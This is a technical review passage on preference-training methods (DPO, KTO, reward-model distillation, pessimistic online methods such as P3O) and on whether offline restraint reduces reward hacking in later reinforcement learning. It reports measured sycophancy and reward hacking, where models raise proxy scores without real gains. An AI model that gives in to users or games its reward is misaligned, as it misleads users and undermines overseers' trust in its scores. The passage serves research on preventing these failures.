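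These results seem to conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, who also tested OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's sycophancy only from 60.5% to 63.8% on a benchmark where users dispute correct answers to maths and medical questions. The difference probably comes from how hard the user pushes. When Blank and colleagues had the user insist on a particular wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. DPO had a large effect only under milder pressure, which the model had usually resisted before DPO.

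A KL penalty would therefore do little to reduce sycophancy in a model that already gives in to users almost every time. An imitation term could increase sycophancy if the preferred responses come from sycophantic models. Developers would then need to correct the fine-tuning data or the preferred responses as well as the preference objective.

### Reward-model distillation

Some methods do reduce the effects of biased data, but they rely on information or assumptions beyond the preference labels. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a separate reward model r, then train the policy's implicit rewards to match it. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the loss is

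( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh )²,

where h is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. If the reward gap is 0.41 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at h = 4.1 nats, a finite target like IPO's but different for each pair. DPO has no such target for a pair with only one label, and Fisch and colleagues point out that β only slows the widening of the gap. With an accurate reward model and training pairs that cover every possible response, the distillation loss leads to the ideal RLHF policy.

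The reward model may itself be wrong, so they also derive a pessimistic version that uses a set S of plausible reward models:

max over π, min over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The first two terms are the average rewards of the policy's responses and the reference policy's responses. For a given r, the best policy is the ideal RLHF policy π_r. Writing r in terms of π_r, as in the derivation of DPO, reduces the expression in braces to

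β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

If one can swap the maximum and the minimum, the solution is the ideal policy closest to the reference in reversed KL divergence. The training loss approximates this by matching the policy to whichever reward model fits it best, while penalising that divergence.

The swap is not valid for a few separate reward models, because they don't form a convex set. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and each of two reward models favours a different response by the same amount. The pessimistic choice is to stay at the reference, because any move loses reward under one of the models. Applying the theorem instead gives the ideal policy for one model or the other. The practical method is therefore less cautious than its derivation suggests, and the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments.

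### The length-bias test

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel every pair and, later, to judge the trained policies. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time in these sets, compared with 61% in the full relabelled dataset.

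The pessimistic version used five reward models, each trained on a subset of the training set chosen so that the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When longer summaries won half the time or less in the full training set, distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When they won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO and IPO were each tuned over seven settings, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

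This success is consistent with the opening argument because the labels were correct by the standard used to judge the policies. The bias came only from which pairs the researchers selected. If the longer summary wins in 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs, taking all of those and 1,500 of the others gives a subset in which it wins 80% of the time, without changing any labels. If labellers had wrongly preferred short summaries, resampling might offset that preference, but developers would need to know how much of it was mistaken.

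The five-model version also depended on knowing that length was the problem. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model brought no gain, and adding the reversed KL penalty to ordinary DPO brought no gain over the distillation methods. Varying the reward models according to a known bias worked better here than either of these more general methods.

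On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without any added bias, the five-model version had a small advantage over DPO. It beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO.

### Assuming a limit on the error

Pessimism can address a misspecified reward if developers are willing to assume how wrong it might be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They then train against the worst reward function that fits this assumption. With both rewards scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the true improvement is at least

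ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − G²),

where G is the gain in proxy reward and D is the χ² divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose D = 2 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation, so G = 1. If ρ = 0.8, the true reward improves by at least 0.2. If ρ = 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2, so the same policy could be worse than the reference. Developers cannot tell from the proxy's scores which case applies, so they would have to estimate ρ from a sample of more trustworthy judgements. In five environments prone to reward hacking, Liu and colleagues found that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that penalises χ² divergence.

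## Does restraint in offline training carry over to later reinforcement learning?

Most evidence so far comes from models tested at the end of preference training. Many developers now follow this training with online reinforcement learning on fresh responses. A conservative offline method would be more useful if it also made this later stage less prone to overoptimisation. Few researchers have tested this, and one study that did reports the opposite effect.

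### Offline preference training as a middle stage

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of post-training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained on a stronger model's outputs, then briefly with DPO, and then with three rounds of reinforcement learning. Its developers designed this sequence to get the most from few training examples. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that configures a shopping platform's recommendations. After SFT, the agent's second training stage combines offline preference learning on logged results with an anchoring component.

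Other developers have dropped the offline stage or moved it online. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase followed directly by reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) keeps DPO's loss but applies it to fresh pairs of responses, which a reward model ranks during training. It reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline training did.

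*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use KTO as the middle stage of training for a 4-billion-parameter shopping agent. The developers chose KTO because it accepts unpaired labels, but the agent solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after it. A version with a "tighter" β overoptimised and did worse in every category, so they started reinforcement learning from the earlier checkpoint. If "tighter" means larger, β should have restrained the model more, but a larger β also strengthens KTO's initial push on each example, which could help explain the result.

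### Why Bathys used KTO

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which KTO did become the middle stage. Bathys is a pair of models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that answer difficult questions through long web searches. After SFT, the researchers marked 5,336 searches good and 5,336 bad. The bad ones included searches that gave wrong answers, timed out or reached conclusions the evidence did not support. The researchers trained one version of each model with KTO on these labels and another with DPO on 7,080 pairs from the same pool. The table shows accuracy (%) on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research.

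| Training | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.5 | 65.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.5 | 63.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 57.0 | 66.5 |

Chen and colleagues chose KTO because it produced the better checkpoint, but its gains over SFT were only seven questions for the smaller model and three for the larger. They warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, since KTO trained on single searches and DPO on pairs. Both methods also used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, although they usually work best with different rates. DPO's worse results could therefore come from poor tuning.

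KTO may have changed these models only slightly, because on longer responses its gradient weakens after a smaller change in each token's probability. If the training software sums log-ratios over a whole search, as the formula does, the gradient from a search with 10,000 model-written tokens halves once their probabilities have changed by about 0.2% on average.

The models became more reluctant to answer. The share of searches that the 27-billion-parameter model completed fell from 84.5% to 73.5%, mostly because more searches timed out. If the overall score counted unfinished searches as wrong, accuracy on completed searches rose from 77% to 90%. After online reinforcement learning, the model completed 94% of searches, with 80% accuracy on those. Overall accuracy rose to 75.5%, and some of the newly completed searches were probably harder. Even so, the model lost some of its learned caution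 about answering during the online stage.

The results of the online reinforcement learning stage depended heavily on the algorithm. Starting from the 27-billion-parameter KTO checkpoint, the established method GSPO lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks by 0.5 to 10 points. The researchers' own variant, which corrects for the way long searches are split into segments, raised three scores by 8 to 13 points and lowered the fourth by 4. Every online run started from a KTO checkpoint, so the results do not show whether KTO prepared the models better than SFT or DPO would have.

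### What the online stage inherits

The formula for the ideal RLHF policy suggests why offline restraint might not carry over. Suppose the offline stage has reward r₁ and coefficient β₁, and the online stage has reward r₂ and coefficient β₂. If the online stage uses the offline checkpoint as its new reference policy, the ideal final policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r₁(x, y)/β₁ + r₂(x, y)/β₂ ).

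A large β₁ shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If the online reward model scores some kind of response 1 point too high and β₂ = 0.1, the online stage multiplies the odds of that response by about 22,000, however large β₁ was.

Offline restraint can even reduce protection. Suppose the offline data correctly rate the same response 0.5 points below its alternatives. With β₁ = 0.1, the offline stage cuts its odds by 5 nats, so after the online stage they are about 150 times their original value. With β₁ = 1, the cut is only 0.5 nats, and the final odds are about 13,000 times their original value. If the online stage instead keeps the original SFT model as its reference, the first term disappears and the ideal final policy does not depend on the offline stage.

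Real training stops well short of the ideal policy and can reinforce only the responses it samples, so the offline stage can still matter by making some responses too rare to appear. Bathys sampled 128 searches per online step, so a behaviour that occurred once in a million searches would appear about once in 7,800 steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether offline restraint makes harmful behaviour rarer or more common at the start of the online stage.

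### "Pessimism's Paradox"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative DPO leads to more reward hacking later, meaning that the model raises its reward score without getting better at the task. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, using β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each copy with online reinforcement learning on GSM8K maths problems. The reward was the average score from three small reward models trained on UltraFeedback, and they measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

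The researchers divided the reward score and the accuracy by their values at the start of online training. They subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio and called the difference the Goodhart gap, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They calculated the cumulative damage by summing the gap over the steps at which it was positive.

| β in DPO | Cumulative damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
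|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied. The reward models disagree more about these responses, which gives online training more errors to exploit.

The statistics cannot support the conclusion. The researchers report a perfect rank correlation between β and damage with p < 0.05, but with only three points, chance alone would produce the same increasing order one time in six. They report no repeated runs, although their recommended protocol asks for at least three random seeds. They also derive an "optimal" β of 1.08 from a curve with three free parameters fitted to the three points. As they acknowledge, such a curve can pass through the points exactly whatever the true relationship is.

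The models in the comparison also differed in how strongly they were penalised during online training for moving away from the DPO checkpoint. The penalty coefficient was proportional to the β used in DPO, so it was nearly eight times larger for the most conservative model than for the least, before an adjustment for how far each policy had moved. Any difference in damage could therefore come from the online penalty rather than the offline stage.

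The measurements contradict much of the proposed mechanism. The three DPO checkpoints had almost identical next-token entropy, at 0.81 to 0.82. During online training, entropy rose slightly in the most conservative model, where the mechanism should have produced the largest fall. The paper concludes that a high β pushes responses away from the reward models' training data, but its measurements show the responses getting closer to that data.

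The theory offers no support either. The proposition is that entropy never rises as β grows, but the proof ends by showing that it never falls. The proof also omits the reference policy's probabilities from the entropy formula, leaving the negative of the KL divergence. The derivation therefore shows only the undisputed result that a larger β keeps the ideal policy closer to the reference.

The damage measure may be the most serious problem. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so dividing by the starting score can produce almost any result. If the average score rises from 0.1 to 1.1 while accuracy stays the same, the gap is 10. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the gap to about 0.1 for the same improvement.

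Dividing by the starting accuracy creates a similar problem. For the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the first test batch contained no correct answers and a later one had about 36% correct, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about one ten-millionth. In that case, any correct answers would make the gap hugely negative, and the damage total would exclude those steps. This alone could explain why the lowest β appeared safest.

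### What a sound test would need

A better experiment would train several checkpoints at each β and give all of them the same online reward, penalty and number of steps. It would also include values of β that work well in practice, since the three in this study are all well above the common default of 0.1. A DPO pair needs a log-ratio gap of 30 nats to reach a margin of 3 at β = 0.1, but only 1.3 nats at β = 2.379, so the three checkpoints may all have stayed close to the original model. Sahoo and colleagues themselves suggest testing five to eight values across a hundredfold range.

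The experiment would also need a run that starts from the SFT model to show whether an offline preference stage helps at all. It should report accuracy and reward scores separately, in their original units. A version with KTO and CPO would show whether the result depends on DPO's kind of restraint. Sahoo and colleagues list KTO among the methods they hope to study next.

Online training would have to run long enough for overoptimisation to appear. *G3PO* (2026) compares online methods this way. It trains models on maths problems for three times the usual length, with a reward that combines a check of the final answer and a learned score for the reasoning steps. During the extra training, the standard method, GRPO, raised the learned score from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The paper's own method, which uses the learned score only to rank answers that the checker has judged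 equally correct, raised it from 0.64 to 0.77 and lost 0.5 points of accuracy. The same design could compare different offline starting points.

### Pessimism during online training

Pessimism can respond more directly if it operates in the online stage, where the training algorithm sees what the policy now writes. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, propose two methods that do this. Pessimistic preference-based policy optimisation (P3O) uses a preference model p(y, y′), which estimates the probability that people prefer response y to response y′. In the version they used on language models, the objective is

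max over π, min over p of { p(π, π̄) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · D(p_fit, p) }.

Here π̄ is a moving average of the policy's earlier versions, p(π, π̄) is the policy's estimated win rate against it, and p_fit is the preference model originally fitted to human comparisons. D measures how far p has moved from p_fit on responses like those in the data. This last term has a minus sign in the paper, but the minimisation makes sense only with a plus.

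Each training step updates the policy to raise its win rate, then updates the preference model to lower that rate. Suppose the policy starts writing extremely long summaries, and p_fit predicts that they would win 70% of the time. If the data contain few summaries of that length, the preference model can lower its estimate to 40% without making D large, and training no longer favours them. If many comparisons support long summaries, lowering the estimate makes D large. RPO has a similar adversary, but its solution becomes a fixed imitation term, whereas P3O's adversary keeps changing with the policy. The second method, PRPO, is the same except that the preference model must follow the Bradley–Terry model.

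Pessimism about preferences has a pitfall that pessimism about rewards avoids. Suppose people always prefer y₁ to y₂, and nobody has compared y₃ with either. A pessimist who always answers y₁ must allow for an opponent who answers y₃ and always wins. Without a KL penalty, the best defence is to answer y₃ half the time, even though nothing is known about its quality. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover well. They prove that the resulting policy beats or ties with any such opponent at least

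1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of the time, counting a tie as half a win. C measures coverage, and ε is the largest average disagreement between plausible preference models on the data. With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 37%. The proof covers the exact restricted problem, while the practical algorithm only approximates it. In the language-model experiments, the researchers also left out the part that steers the opponent towards the data, because the reference policy already resembled the source of the data.

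The researchers tested P3O and PRPO on Reddit summaries, using a 770-million-parameter policy, and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using an 8-billion-parameter one. They compared these methods with DPO, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which trains against a preference model without pessimism. They tuned each method for its best result, which meant a strong KL penalty for DPO and REINFORCE. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the responses.

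On summaries, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates against the reference policy than all three alternatives. Prolonged training did not reduce these win rates, but it made DPO substantially worse. Summaries from P3O and PRPO settled at about the average length of the preferred summaries in the data, while the other methods produced much longer ones.

The results on helpfulness were less clear. Models trained with REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers 40% to 50% longer than those trained with P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's answers became lists, as did more than half of Nash-EMA's. The judge nevertheless rated Nash-EMA about as highly as the pessimistic methods, and preferred it in direct comparisons. When Gupta and colleagues asked for answers that were both helpful and concise, P3O and PRPO did much better. The ranking therefore depends on whether extra length counts as a fault.

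These experiments show that pessimism in the online stage can limit overoptimisation where offline restraint has no clear effect. However, P3O requires training a preference model alongside the policy, and its adversary can lower an estimate only slightly when many biased comparisons support it.

### What restraint costs

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including those that the data support well. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested PPO with and without the penalty. Without it, PPO exploited an ordinary reward model, but with a reward model trained to be pessimistic, it found good policies far from the reference. A strong KL penalty would have ruled those policies out.

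CPO's benchmark scores show both a benefit and a drawback of restraint. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) lists results for two models trained on UltraFeedback, with the earlier methods' chat scores again taken from the SimPO paper. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy (%) on GSM8K maths problems.

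| Training | Chat, Mistral 7B | Maths, Mistral 7B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Maths, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 28.1 | 6.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 38.7 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 22.7 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 46.9 |

DPO improved chat performance the most but lowered maths accuracy by 6 to 8 points. CPO matched or improved on the SFT model's maths accuracy but gained much less on chat. A developer planning later reinforcement learning on maths might prefer to start from the CPO checkpoint, although nobody has shown that its advantage would last through that training.

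Another problem with a fixed imitation weight is that the imitation term comes to dominate as the preference gradient fades. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), this can move the model away from the reference policy and cause overfitting.

In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) argue that DPO itself is too conservative when the data are weak. They trained Llama 2 70B to answer hotel reviews, using managers' replies as the preferred responses. In their view, DPO's KL constraint forces the policy to match the distribution of these imperfect replies. They prefer a support constraint, which only requires the policy to avoid replies that the managers would almost never write.

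DPO constrains a policy less tightly than the argument implies, since at β = 0.1 a one-point reward advantage can outweigh a very low reference probability. But the problem remains for good responses that the reference policy almost never produces, particularly at a larger β.

Their remedy does not clearly relax anything. It adds a term

λ · E[ log p(y|x) ], averaged over the policy's own responses,

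where p is a separate model's estimate of how likely a manager would be to write the reply. This rewards the policy for producing typical managers' replies, which is a further restraint. In their own performance bound, a larger λ increases the part that represents the cost of caution.

Removing the term lowered the similarity score between the model's replies and the managers' from 0.209 to 0.177 for negative reviews, and from 0.386 to 0.343 for positive ones. Since the term rewards resemblance to managers' replies, it would be expected to raise this score whether or not the replies were better. Human judges strongly preferred the full system to GPT-4, but that system included three other changes to the training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of this term alone.

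### Why iterative training often beats offline training

Iterative DPO repeatedly samples new responses from the policy, uses a preference model to pick the best and worst, and trains on the resulting pairs. It usually does better than offline DPO, even when the preference model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues found this puzzling, since new samples add no information about what people prefer.

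The experiments used a gold reward model and Pythia policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses. DPO also completely memorised randomly flipped labels, while the separate model, built on the same network, could not. The separate model's inability to memorise therefore acts as a restraint that DPO lacks.

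To use this advantage offline, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a mixture of the recorded labels and the separate model's probabilities. They called the method DP3O, which is unrelated to P3O. The table shows the larger policy's win rates (%), averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and with the preferred responses in the data.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
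|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| cDPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The separate preference model therefore seems to explain part of the gap, and the rest may come from training on fresh responses. cDPO, which assumed that 30% of labels were wrong, scored below DPO even when that assumption was correct, so discounting all labels equally can do more harm than good.

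Training on fresh responses made results worse when the preference model was poor. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round and ended up beating the SFT model in only 17% of comparisons, while offline DPO still won 52%. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) likewise describes iterative DPO as prone to overoptimisation when preferences are noisy or the reference policy changes repeatedly. A fixed dataset limits how far feedback can move the model, whether that feedback is good or bad.
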